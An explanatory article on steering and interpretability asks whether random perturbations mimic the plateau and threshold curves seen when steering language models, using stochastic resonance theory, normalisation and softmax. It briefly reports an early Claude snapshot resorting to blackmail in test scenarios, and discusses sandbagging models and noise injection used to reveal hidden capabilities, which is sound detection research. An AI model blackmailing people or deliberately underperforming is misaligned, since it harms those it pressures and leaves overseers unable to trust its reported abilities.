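# Can random perturbations mimic threshold and plateau effects in language models?

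## What a response curve is and what people infer from it

In interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, a response curve plots how much a language model changes as a researcher pushes its internal state further along one direction. In many of these curves, almost nothing happens at first, and then the output flips. It's natural to infer that the push has triggered a mechanism dedicated to the concept the direction represents. But the model may respond this way to a push in almost any direction, including a random one. The shape would then be a property of the network in general and have little to do with the concept.

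### Pushing an activation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token gets a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, it contains 4,096 numbers. The base activation is the vector the model produces for an input at a given layer, before anyone changes it.

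A direction is a way to move in that 4,096-dimensional space, and a popular hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. The usual way to find one is to run two sets of prompts that differ in a single concept (safe and malicious requests about code, say), average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a contrastive direction. Steering means adding some amount of a direction while the model runs, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write as

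h ← h + αv

where h is the base activation, v the direction and α the strength. The model's weights stay as they were.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, for example, Srivastav (2026) got Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model, to write Chinese where it would otherwise have written English. He did this by pushing the model's activations at layer 18 of 24 along a direction computed from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences. The strength of the push, α, is measured in multiples of the average gap between English and Chinese activations along that direction. At α = 5, 99.4% of the characters in the output were Chinese, compared with almost none without the push.

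Papers measure strength in different units. Srivastav uses multiples of the gap between two languages, while Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, use fractions of the average length of a residual-stream activation. If researchers don't rescale v, the same α can produce pushes of very different sizes. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), for example, the model at α = 3 stayed coherent under an "autonomy" vector of length 10.58 and collapsed under a "deference" vector of length 28.54. The paper concludes that coherence depends on the direction of a push as well as its size. That may well be right, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because the deference push was also much larger.

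Other researchers measure strength as an angle. They rotate the base activation toward the chosen direction and hold its length fixed, so that nothing changes except where it points. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

where a is the base activation, ‖a‖ its length, and u the part of the direction that lies at right angles to a, scaled to length 1. At 0° nothing has moved. At 90° none of the original activation is left. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, carry on around the full circle. They had tried straight pushes first and ran into trouble far out, where the activations got so long that the layers of some models did little more than add a constant.

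### What goes on the vertical axis

The most direct way to measure a perturbation's effect is to run the model with and without it and compute the straight-line distance between the two vectors at some late layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb layer 2 and measure at the second-to-last layer, because flat stretches in the curve become more pronounced with more layers in between.

Another option is to compare the predictions themselves. If P(z) is the probability of next token z in the normal run and Q(z) its probability after the push, the KL divergence is

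KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) · log( P(z) / Q(z) )

summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the push changed nothing, and it grows as tokens that were likely in the normal run become unlikely. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) has curves of this kind averaged over about 2 million tokens, for pushes of length 0 to 101. For scale, two real activations at the layer in question lie about 82 apart on average.

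KL divergence is zero when there is no perturbation and can't be negative, so a smooth KL curve must start with zero slope. It therefore starts out nearly flat regardless of the network. Distance, by contrast, normally grows in proportion to a small enough perturbation, so a long flat stretch in a distance curve needs an explanation from inside the network.

The third common measure is how often the model behaves in a particular way. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the shorter account of the emotion study, reports that an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of test scenarios. Steering with a "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with a "calm" vector lowered it. When the behaviour is harder to spot, researchers often use a second model to judge the outputs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues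 sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, then used Gemma 3 12B to label whether the concept was present in each one.

A plotted rate can show a threshold even when the model changes gradually. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the probability of concept-related words may climb steadily while still being too low for any of them to appear in a sample. The plotted rate then stays near zero before seeming to rise suddenly.

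### Shapes, and two meanings of "plateau"

The response curve that attracts the most attention is flat at first and then jumps. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), a study of steering through single neurons, gives a clear example. While a model did symbolic arithmetic, the experimenters injected the direction of a neuron tied to the choice of operator. At low strengths, the model kept adding. It switched to multiplying once its activation had turned far enough toward the injected direction (a cosine of about 0.3), and at still higher strengths its output became incoherent. The flat part at the start is an activation plateau, and the strength at which the response leaves it is the threshold.

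But researchers often use "threshold" more loosely, to mean the strength at which the response passes a level they chose. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare directions in pairs and set the level at half the peak response of the weaker one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) uses a fixed late-layer distance of 20. Both are sensible ways to compare directions, but a straight line will also cross a preset level somewhere, so a threshold in this sense is not evidence of a jump.

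Many response curves are smooth. In the same single-neuron study, refusal increased gradually and reached half its effect at a cosine of about 0.45. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports response curves for five moral concepts in Llama 3.1 8B that are straight enough (R² of at least 0.90) to summarise each with a single slope. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise scores a steering vector by the slope of a line fitted through seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. However, a slope alone would not show a jump in the curve.

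A response may level off, or saturate, at high strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve in a simplified model, and they found mostly the same shape in real models. Some of this leveling off is again built into the measure, since no rate can pass 100% and Srivastav's was already at 99.4%.

People use "plateau" for both flat parts of an S-shaped curve, which causes confusion. The first is the activation plateau, where the push has had almost no effect yet, and the second is saturation, where pushing harder adds no further effect because the push has already had its full effect. An explanation of one may not explain the other, so from here on "plateau" means only the activation plateau.

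Not every curve fits this scheme. In the emotion study, moderate steering with an "anger" vector increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to expose the secret to the whole company, giving up its leverage. A plot of the blackmail rate would turn downward at that strength, even though steering was having a larger effect on the model's behavior.

### The graded-response criterion

The graded-response criterion is the rule that an orderly response curve points to a dedicated mechanism. Hardly anyone states it explicitly, but it strongly influences how people read their plots. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that adding an "analogy" direction to Gemma 2 9B raised the quality of its analogies and subtracting it lowered them, and concludes that the direction acts as a "continuous bidirectional dial". *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*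 (2026) uses the language of pharmacology, describing dose-response curves with a flip point, a sweet spot and a collapse point. Finlayson and colleagues describe steering as moving an activation from one attracting basin to another, which would make the threshold the border between them. In an interim report on activation plateaus in GPT-2, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) interpreted the flat stretch as a possible sign of error correction, in which the network removes small disturbances. They also warned that the result might only mean "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

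This inference is appealing because a push that only damaged the model would be expected to produce incoherent text, and to make it worse as the push grew stronger. A response that stays the same at first, then changes to something meaningful and holds steady looks more like the result of a switch than of damage.

Similar reasoning appeared earlier in medicine. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) listed a "biological gradient, or dose-response curve" among nine things to consider before calling an association causal. His example was lung cancer deaths rising in line with the number of cigarettes smoked daily. In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) warned that such a relationship can easily arise from confounding, and suggested negative controls as a more useful check on specificity.

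In steering, unlike in epidemiology, the experimenter sets the dose, so we know the push caused the change. But a push along the "desperate" vector also has a certain length and moves the activation away from where it would normally be. We can't tell from the curve alone whether the effect came from the push's direction, its length, or the departure from normal activations.

### Two claims in one

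The criterion assumes that only real mechanisms produce thresholds. This conflates the claim that something between the perturbation and the measurement is nonlinear with the claim that the nonlinearity belongs to the concept the vector is named after.

The first claim is that some nonlinearity exists, and a real bend in a distance curve does establish this. If every step from the push to the late layer were linear, doubling the push would double the distance, and the curve would be a straight line through the origin. But transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, are nonlinear by construction, so this was never in doubt. A bend in a curve of KL divergence or behaviour rates may not establish even this much, because the measure itself can produce the bend.

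The second claim is the interesting one, and the shape gives it very little support. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) contains a nice illustration. The experimenters showed models two sentences, disturbed the activations of one of them, and asked an easy question such as which sentence was about dogs. The disturbance was either random noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero. Every model scored perfectly until the disturbance passed some strength, and then accuracy fell. That is a flat stretch and a threshold with no concept direction anywhere in the experiment. (The score can't rise above perfect, which helps to make the flat part flat.)

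*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar distinction for steering in general. A vector that reliably shifts behaviour can be used to control the model. Claiming that the model represents the concept requires further evidence, such as specificity, that the vector matches an internal variable the model uses for that concept.

The second claim can be tested with a random direction, one that has no concept attached. Researchers push equally hard along it and plot the same measure. There are several ways to draw a random direction, and the choice matters. If the curve has the same flat stretch and the same jump, the shape is not evidence for the concept. If it doesn't, the concept direction has some property that random ones lack, though that property could be something more ordinary than the concept, such as lying along an axis where activations already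 vary a lot.

The measure also has to suit the claim. In Srivastav's random control, a push of equal length produced only 2.7% Chinese characters, compared with 99.4% for the tested direction. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, the analogy direction raised the score to 3.94, while random vectors left it at about 3.22. These results show that the outcome is specific to the direction, but they don't show whether the threshold is. A random push might have made the late layers jump just as sharply to a different English sentence, and a count of Chinese characters would have missed it.

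### How far apart random directions are

The test works only if random directions rarely point along the concept direction, and in high dimensions they rarely do. Let r be a vector of length 1, drawn so that every direction is equally likely. If we choose the axes so that the concept direction is the first one, the cosine between the two is the first coordinate of r. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about 1/√d, and the same holds for two random directions. For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016, an angle of about 89°.

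A random push of length 64 moves the activation only about 1 unit along the concept direction, forward or back. If random pushes cross a threshold at roughly the same strength as pushes along the concept direction, accidental overlap with the concept can't be the reason.

A random push overlaps slightly with almost every direction. On average, a tenth of its squared length lies along any 410 mutually perpendicular directions, which make up a tenth of the space. The part of the push along those directions is therefore nearly a third as long as the whole push. A random push is also almost perpendicular to the base activation, so adding one of the same length turns the activation by about 45° and makes it about 41% longer. This arithmetic doesn't apply to real activations, because they don't spread evenly over all directions, and two of them can have a cosine far above 0.016.

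## Theory: how noise and a fixed threshold produce the same curves

As noise increases, the response of a detector with one fixed threshold stays flat, rises and then levels off, so a curve of this shape doesn't require a neural network. Physicists have studied such systems since the early 1980s, mostly because of stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise improves a nonlinear system's response to a weak signal. Their theory also covers noise with no signal, which is the closest match to pushing a language model in a random direction.

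### How noise can help

The idea came from a puzzle about ice ages, which Gammaitoni, Hänggi and colleagues recount in their review *Stochastic resonance* (1998). Ice sheets have advanced about every 100,000 years. The only known astronomical cycle of similar length is a change in the shape of Earth's orbit, which alters incoming sunlight by about 0.1%. Roberto Benzi and his collaborators proposed that the climate has two stable states, cold and warm, and that random fluctuations switch it between them. The orbital cycle is too weak to force a switch, but it makes switching slightly easier at some times than at others, so the random switches tend to follow the cycle's timing. Climate scientists still dispute this explanation, but researchers have found the same mechanism in many other systems, including lasers and electronic circuits.

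Physicists usually model it as a particle in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. A weak periodic force tilts the landscape back and forth, never far enough to roll the particle over the hill. Random jolts sometimes carry it over, at an average rate of

r = (1 / (√2 · π)) · exp(−ΔV / D)

where D is the intensity of the noise and ΔV the height of the hill, which is 1/4 in the units Gammaitoni and colleagues use. The rate is very sensitive to noise: doubling D from 0.05 to 0.1 makes crossings about 12 times as frequent. The size of the particle's response to the periodic force is then roughly proportional to

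(1 / D) · 2r / √(4r² + Ω²)

where Ω is the frequency of the force. With little noise, r is almost zero and the particle stays in its valley. As the noise grows, crossings become frequent enough to follow the force, and the response grows too. With too much noise, the particle flips many times within each cycle whichever way the landscape tilts, and the 1/D term pulls the response down. The result is an inverted U, with its peak roughly where the average wait between crossings equals half the period of the force.

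The classic effect combines a threshold or barrier, a weak signal, and noise. In *What Is Stochastic Resonance?*, McDonnell and Abbott (2009) argue for a much broader definition that includes any improvement in signal processing due to noise. The narrow definition is more helpful for judging claims about language models, because an experiment can check for each component. The broader one may suit biologists looking for useful randomness.

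### A detector with a threshold of 1

Suppose a detector fires whenever its input exceeds 1. The input is a signal s plus Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. For the detector to fire, the noise must exceed the gap 1 − s, so

P(fire) = Q((1 − s) / σ)

where Q(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies above x. A signal of 0.8 never fires this detector on its own. Adding noise gives the following probabilities.

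| Noise σ | Fires with signal (s = 0.8) | Fires without signal (s = 0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| 0.25 | 0.212 | 0.000 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.023 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.159 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.309 | 0.152 |
| 10 | 0.492 | 0.460 | 0.032 |

The last column shows the inverted U. At σ = 0.1, the detector detects the signal only about once in 44 tries. At σ = 10, it fires nearly half the time whether or not there is a signal. The difference peaks where σ² = 0.48 / ln 5, or σ ≈ 0.55.

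This works only when the signal is too weak to fire the detector by itself. At s = 1.2 the signal is strong enough without noise, so adding noise only lowers the difference, which is 0.977 at σ = 0.1 and 0.633 at σ = 0.5, and keeps falling as σ increases.

The column without a signal matters most for interpreting steering experiments. It is flat at first because, at σ = 0.1, the noise would have to reach ten standard deviations to fire the detector. It then climbs, passing 1% at σ ≈ 0.43, and levels off towards 0.5. If researchers plotted this column as a response curve, with σ as the strength, they would see an activation plateau, a threshold and saturation. They would then conclude, by the graded-response criterion, that the noise had triggered a dedicated mechanism.

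They would be partly right, because the detector does have a threshold, and its value can be worked out from the curve. For example, if the detector fired above 2, the curve would pass 1% at σ ≈ 0.86. But the noise carries no signal, so the shape of the curve can't be evidence of a signal. A detector for cats and a detector for dogs would give identical curves here if they had the same threshold.

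Noise adds no information about the signal. It helps because the threshold is in the wrong place. If the signal is present half the time and σ = 0.1, a detector that fires above 1 is right about 51% of the time. Lowering its threshold to 0.4 would make it right 99.997% of the time. At σ = 0.5 the badly set detector improves to 66%, which is still worse than the well-set one at 79%. McDonnell and Abbott describe a long argument over this point, set off by the biologist Jakob Tougaard, who held that stochastic resonance is always a poor way to improve detection. They reply that real systems often can't reach the ideal setting and that detection isn't always the goal, which can be true even if Tougaard is right. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) uses the same property to separate stochastic resonance from other cases in which a network works best with some noise. Where there is resonance,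 changing something other than the noise would also improve the system.

### Nerve cells

In 1993, Douglass and colleagues looked for the effect in touch-sensitive nerve cells from a crayfish's tail fan. They stimulated a cell with a single tone plus an adjustable amount of noise and measured how clearly the tone's frequency stood out in the cell's firing. Gammaitoni and colleagues show that the signal-to-noise ratio in this experiment rises to a peak and then falls as the noise increases. At low noise levels, the ratio drops less than the theory predicts because the cell has its own noise, which the experimenters couldn't turn off.

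André Longtin and colleagues played an 800 Hz tone to a cat at 60 and 30 decibels and recorded the firing of its auditory nerve. The intervals between firings clustered around multiples of the tone's period (1.25 milliseconds), with fewer and fewer at the longer multiples. The researchers then computed how long the particle in the two-valley model takes to cross the hill and come back. They got an excellent fit to each recording by adjusting only the noise intensity.

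But a nerve cell doesn't have two stable states. It returns to rest by itself after it fires, so Gammaitoni and colleagues say the two-valley model describes neurons poorly. That model reproduced the data with the wrong mechanism. Similarly, a curve can fit a language model's data without showing how the language model works.

McDonnell and Abbott also caution that the crayfish experiment showed only that the cells are nonlinear systems capable of stochastic resonance, not that crayfish use it, because both the tone and the noise came from outside the animal. Hänggi, in *Stochastic Resonance in Biology*, thinks some biological systems may use stochastic resonance. In experiments, the first on 22 people, Herrmann's *Enhanced neural speech tracking through noise indicates stochastic resonance in humans* found that background noise strengthened the brain's tracking of speech, but this noise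 also came from outside.

### How noise hides a threshold

Noise can also make a sharp threshold look gradual. Without noise, a plot of the detector's firing against the signal is a vertical step at s = 1. With σ = 0.5, the step becomes a smooth S-shaped curve, with the detector firing 10% of the time at s ≈ 0.36 and 90% at s ≈ 1.64. According to McDonnell and Abbott, analyses of nerve cells showed this smoothing in 1971, well before anyone used the term stochastic resonance.

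Engineers add noise on purpose to smooth thresholds. A device that rounds 0.3 to the nearest whole number always gets 0. If it first adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5, it gets 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average is 0.3. This technique, called dithering, makes the average output rise in a straight line with the input instead of in steps. Gammaitoni and colleagues note that it works best when the range of the noise matches the rounding step.

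Averaging over prompts that differ has the same effect, even without noise. Suppose each of 100 prompts flips abruptly from one answer to another, and the strengths at which they flip are normally distributed around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The averaged curve will rise gently, from 10% at a strength of about 2.4 to 90% at about 7.6. A response curve straight enough to summarise with one slope may therefore be an average of many jumps, and researchers can't tell unless they plot the prompts separately. Sampling adds to the problem, because even a single prompt will give a smooth curve of behaviour rates if the model chooses its tokens at random from its predicted probabilities.

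Groups of detectors can use this smoothing. *Optimal Stimulus and Noise Distributions for Information Transmission via Suprathreshold Stochastic Resonance* explains that researchers generally thought noise could help a single threshold only if the signal was below it. Stocks (2000) showed that noise can help an array of identical thresholds even when the signal is above them, an effect he called suprathreshold stochastic resonance.

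If 100 detectors all fire above 1 and receive the same signal, then without noise all 100 fire at both 1.2 and 1.6, so the number firing can't distinguish the two signals. If each detector has its own noise with σ = 0.5, about 66 fire at 1.2 and 88 at 1.6, give or take 3 to 5. The noise has to be independent, because detectors that all receive the same random number again fire all together or not at all. *M-ary suprathreshold stochastic resonance* (McDonnell and Gao, 2014) likewise describes the effect as appearing only with several noisy elements in parallel.

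### A fixed vector is a bias

In most steering experiments, researchers add the same vector on every trial, even when they drew it at random, so the vector isn't noise in the theory's sense. If some part of the network works like the detector above and reads a single number from the activation, adding the vector with strength α changes that number by αb, where b depends on how the vector lines up with the direction the detector reads. Because b is the same on every trial, the vector acts as a constant bias.

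If b = 0.5 and there's no signal, the detector never fires below α = 2 and always fires above it. With the signal of 0.8, it starts firing at α = 0.4. Between these strengths, the detector fires exactly when the signal is present. The push has the same effect as lowering the threshold. If b = −0.5, the push moves the input away from the threshold, and the detector doesn't fire at any strength. A random vector is equally likely to push the input toward the threshold or away from it.

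The noise theory applies when researchers average over many random vectors. If b follows a standard normal distribution across vectors, the share of vectors that fire the detector at strength α, with no signal, is Q(1/α). This is the no-signal column of the table with α in place of σ, and random directions in a transformer give a formula of the same form. The average curve is smooth even though half the individual curves are sharp steps and the other half stay at zero.

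In a real network, however, many neurons receive the same activation. A single fixed vector shifts each neuron's input by a different constant, moving some towards their thresholds and others away. A measure summed over thousands of neurons can therefore be smooth even for one vector on one trial.

Redrawing the vector on every trial makes the perturbation noisy again, so at a given strength the detector fires on some trials and not on others. Redrawing it for every token also changes the perturbation's effective strength. If a later layer averages over 100 tokens, independent noise shrinks to a tenth of its size, while a fixed vector stays the same size. Two perturbations of equal length per token can therefore have very different effects on the model.

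Gammaitoni and colleagues also consider noise that changes slowly, which falls between fresh noise and a fixed vector. In the two-valley model, slower noise weakens the resonance and moves its peak to higher intensities. Part of the reason is that they hold D constant, which makes slower noise smaller, so the result doesn't transfer directly to vectors of fixed length. Still, a fixed vector is the limiting case of slow noise, so we can't assume it will have the same effect as fresh noise.

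### Does noise help language models in this way?

Some artificial networks show stochastic resonance. *Stochastic Resonance Improves the Detection of Low Contrast Images in Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a digit recogniser that could also answer that an image was empty. It was built on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input step by step. When digits were too faint to recognise, adding noise restored some of its accuracy, and the best amount of noise depended on how faint they were. Without the "empty" option, the network performed better and noise no longer helped, as expected if that option had acted as a badly placed threshold. *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* (2026) also reports an inverted U in a model of biological neurons, which reproduced rare events most faithfully at moderate noise.

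The most similar-sounding result in language models concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Tice and colleagues (2024) found that adding Gaussian noise to the weights of sandbagging models sometimes raised their accuracy, whereas it tended to make other models worse. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the main effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths questions, but only for some random seeds. Each seed fixes one draw of the noise, which stays in the weights for every question, so it is a bias in the sense above. Biases of random sign would raise accuracy for only some seeds, as happened here.

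*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tried a version of the method on two models that a red team had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. It divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were performing well (p = 0.018). The gains were inconsistent and often appeared even after the password had unlocked the model. In earlier tests on models that were only prompted to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

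Choosing the best of several noise levels also inflates this ratio. Suppose noise only reshuffles which questions a model gets right, leaving its true accuracy at 50%. With 100 questions and five noise levels, luck alone would produce a ratio of about 1.12. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that noise helped, though this doesn't explain why sandbagging tasks gained more than others.

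Even the clear gains aren't stochastic resonance in the narrow sense, where noise lifts a weak signal over a threshold. The hidden ability is not a weak signal, since the password brings it out at full strength. A simpler explanation is that noise breaks the suppression before it breaks the ability. If the suppression fails at a noise level of 1 and the ability fails at 3, accuracy will be low, then high, then low again, forming an inverted U.

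Results for noise in activations are weaker still. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports experiments that added random vectors of a set length at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some vectors made the model more likely to admit that it had followed a hint, or to answer sums correctly despite an instruction to make mistakes. In a different, password-locked model, noise didn't help when the model always chose its most likely token. When it sampled, the best of 100 vectors gave a small improvement. Picking the best of 100 again favours lucky draws, and the experiments don't include a weak signal of known size.

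Other methods use noise to generate variety. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) adds different noise to several copies of a model's reasoning and treats agreement among the answers as a sign that they are correct. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (Liu et al., 2026) perturbs weights or activations during sampling, which makes hallucinations easier to detect. A moderate amount of noise may again work best because, according to *GTS* (2026), weak noise explores too few lines of reasoning and strong noise scatters them too widely. That trade-off can produce an inverted U, but it comes from searching among alternatives.

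A more suggestive case comes from *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which tests models on data from physics experiments. On one question, a little noise in the data moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from a completely wrong answer to a less wrong one, and more noise turned its answers into something like a random walk. The paper suggests that the noise may have knocked the model out of a bad shortcut. This rise and fall occurred on a single question, though, and scores across the benchmark fell as noise increased. *Sub-token ViT Embedding via Stochastic Resonance Transformers* (Lao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does use the term "stochastic resonance" for transformers that process images. Its method shifts an image by less than the width of one patch, runs the network on each shifted copy and combines the results, which improved performance by up to 14.9%. The method resembles dithering, and the abstract calls it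 "inspired by" stochastic resonance, but the paper doesn't test whether a noisy transformer detects faint signals better.

None of these transformer experiments both uses a weak signal of known size and measures a peak in detection as noise increases, so applying stochastic resonance to language models is an inference from other systems. A direct test seems feasible. An experimenter could push the model along a concept direction to just below the concept's threshold, add fresh noise on every trial, and count how often the concept appears with and without the push. If the difference between the two counts peaks at a moderate noise level, the transformer is behaving like the detector.

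The no-signal curve has better support. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) added Gaussian noise to GPT-2 models trained to solve maths problems in steps. In the version that wrote out each step as text, accuracy stayed flat at low noise and then dropped sharply. The explanation is that the model writes whichever token has the highest score, so noise changes nothing until it closes the gap Δ between the top two scores. The paper derives

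accuracy = Φ(Δ / (cσ))

where Φ(x) = 1 − Q(x) and c is a scaling constant. The error rate is then Q(Δ / (cσ)), which is the formula for the detector without a signal, with Δ as its threshold. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, Δ is at least ln 99, or about 4.6. At 0.6 the guaranteed gap is only about 0.4.

A second version of GPT-2 passed its internal vectors from one step to the next without writing tokens. Its accuracy fell even with the smallest amounts of noise, so there was no flat stretch. Choosing a token discards any noise too small to change the choice, but passing on a vector carries that noise into the next step. The flat stretch in the first version therefore came from the rule for choosing tokens, which does not depend on the subject of the problem.

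## Theory: why transformers flatten and jump in almost any direction

Several steps in a transformer bend the response curve whatever the direction of the perturbation. Normalisation makes responses saturate, softmax and token choice turn gradual changes into thresholds, and the researcher's scoring can sharpen a threshold further. Based on simple geometry, random directions should give curves of the same shape as a concept direction, but at much higher strengths.

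### Normalisation makes every push saturate

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Before each step, the model rescales a copy of the activation to a standard length. Many current models do this with RMSNorm, which computes

LN(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

and then multiplies each of the d entries by a fixed learned factor. The length of h cancels out, so a push can only affect the next step by turning the activation.

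If v has length 1 and is perpendicular to the base activation h, as a random direction nearly is, a push of strength α turns the activation by arctan(α/‖h‖). A push a quarter as long as h turns it by 14°, one of equal length by 45°, one four times as long by 76°, and one sixteen times as long by 86°. The last step quadruples the push but adds only 10°, and no perpendicular push can turn the activation a full 90°. The rotation therefore saturates for every such v, whether or not v represents a concept. If v already has a cosine of 0.3 with h, the rotation levels off at a slightly smaller angle, 73°, because the activation then points along v.

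Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a similar result for the whole network. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the term αv survives to the end. What the layers add stays bounded however large α becomes, because they read normalised activations. At high strength αv therefore outweighs everything else, the final normalisation removes its length, and the token scores approach

LN(v) · Wᵀ

where W is the matrix that converts the final vector into one score per token. The prompt has dropped out of this expression. The proof needs only that v isn't zero (or, for LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the mean, that its entries aren't all equal). So a random vector saturates too, just with different tokens on top.

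This also explains why Finlayson and colleagues had trouble with long straight pushes. A layer adds an update of limited size, which has little effect when the activation is very long.

However, normalisation doesn't explain activation plateaus. The arctan curve is steepest at the start, where a plateau is flat, and experiments still found plateaus in a model without LayerNorm.

### From scores to tokens

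The network's final layer gives each candidate token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of one of them is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is its logit minus the other's.

Suppose a concept-related token starts 6 logits behind, and each unit of strength adds 1 to its score.

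| Strength α | Lead in logits | Probability of the token | Highest-scoring token? | Probability of five correct in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | No | 0.000 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.047 | No | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.500 | Tie | 0.031 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.953 | Yes | 0.784 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.998 | Yes | 0.988 |

The lead rises in a straight line, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, the output switches at α = 6, where the push cancels the other token's margin.

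Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found such straight lines in a real model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, some typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic persona, and steered it with contrastive directions. They modelled the log-odds of the persona's answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the alternative) as

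aα + b + (a term that grows with the number of examples in the prompt)

where a and b are constants. The formula predicted probabilities at strengths left out of the fit with an average correlation of 0.98. It held for strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others, and it fits averages over many prompts better than single answers.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief in the persona. That may be right, but the S-shape is weak evidence for it, since any direction that changes the log-odds linearly gives the same shape. Their more interesting result is that the same direction needed less strength to flip the answer when the prompt contained more examples of the persona, so the threshold depends on both the direction and the prompt. Their formula predicted the crossing points with a correlation of 0.97.

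Attention also uses softmax, to set how much each token draws on each earlier one. If one earlier token scores 6 logits above its only competitor, it gets 99.8% of the weight, and it still gets 95.3% when that gap is halved. So as a push closes and then reverses the gap, the attention output barely changes at first and then switches to the competitor. This could produce a flat stretch and a jump inside the network, and a push in almost any direction will change some of these gaps.

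### Thresholds made by scoring

The last column of the table gives the probability that the model gets five tokens in a row right, assuming the tokens are independent and each has the probability in the third column. This is the third column raised to the fifth power, so it stays near zero for longer and then climbs more steeply. A researcher who counts an answer as correct only when all five tokens are right will see a sharper threshold than one who scores each token separately.

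*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this arithmetic to challenge reports of "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in large ones. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models' accuracy jumped with size, but when Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two pass/fail measures, which check whether the answer matches exactly and whether the top choice is correct.

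Later work showed that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks rose sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level, even when measured by the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. The models' results on addition fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure.

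*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews this debate and also criticises the digit count. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong, yet it is off by 7,000. The review also cites opposing evidence from an analysis of thousands of models, which found gradual change on all twelve benchmarks it covered. It concludes that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and that an internal mechanism that explains the ability is better evidence. These curves plot ability against model size or training, but the graded-response criterion has the same weakness when the horizontal axis is steering strength.

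One remedy is to plot the scores themselves. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) both measure the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of its opposite. Token choice and pass/fail marking don't affect this difference, so any jump in it must come from the network. Normalisation can still make it saturate. For abilities in general, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends continuous scores, along with separate curves for easy and hard questions and a search for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

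When a second model judges the outputs, it can change the shape of the measured curve. As Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. They traced the first rise to the judge, which had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt removed most of that rise.

### The curve for random directions

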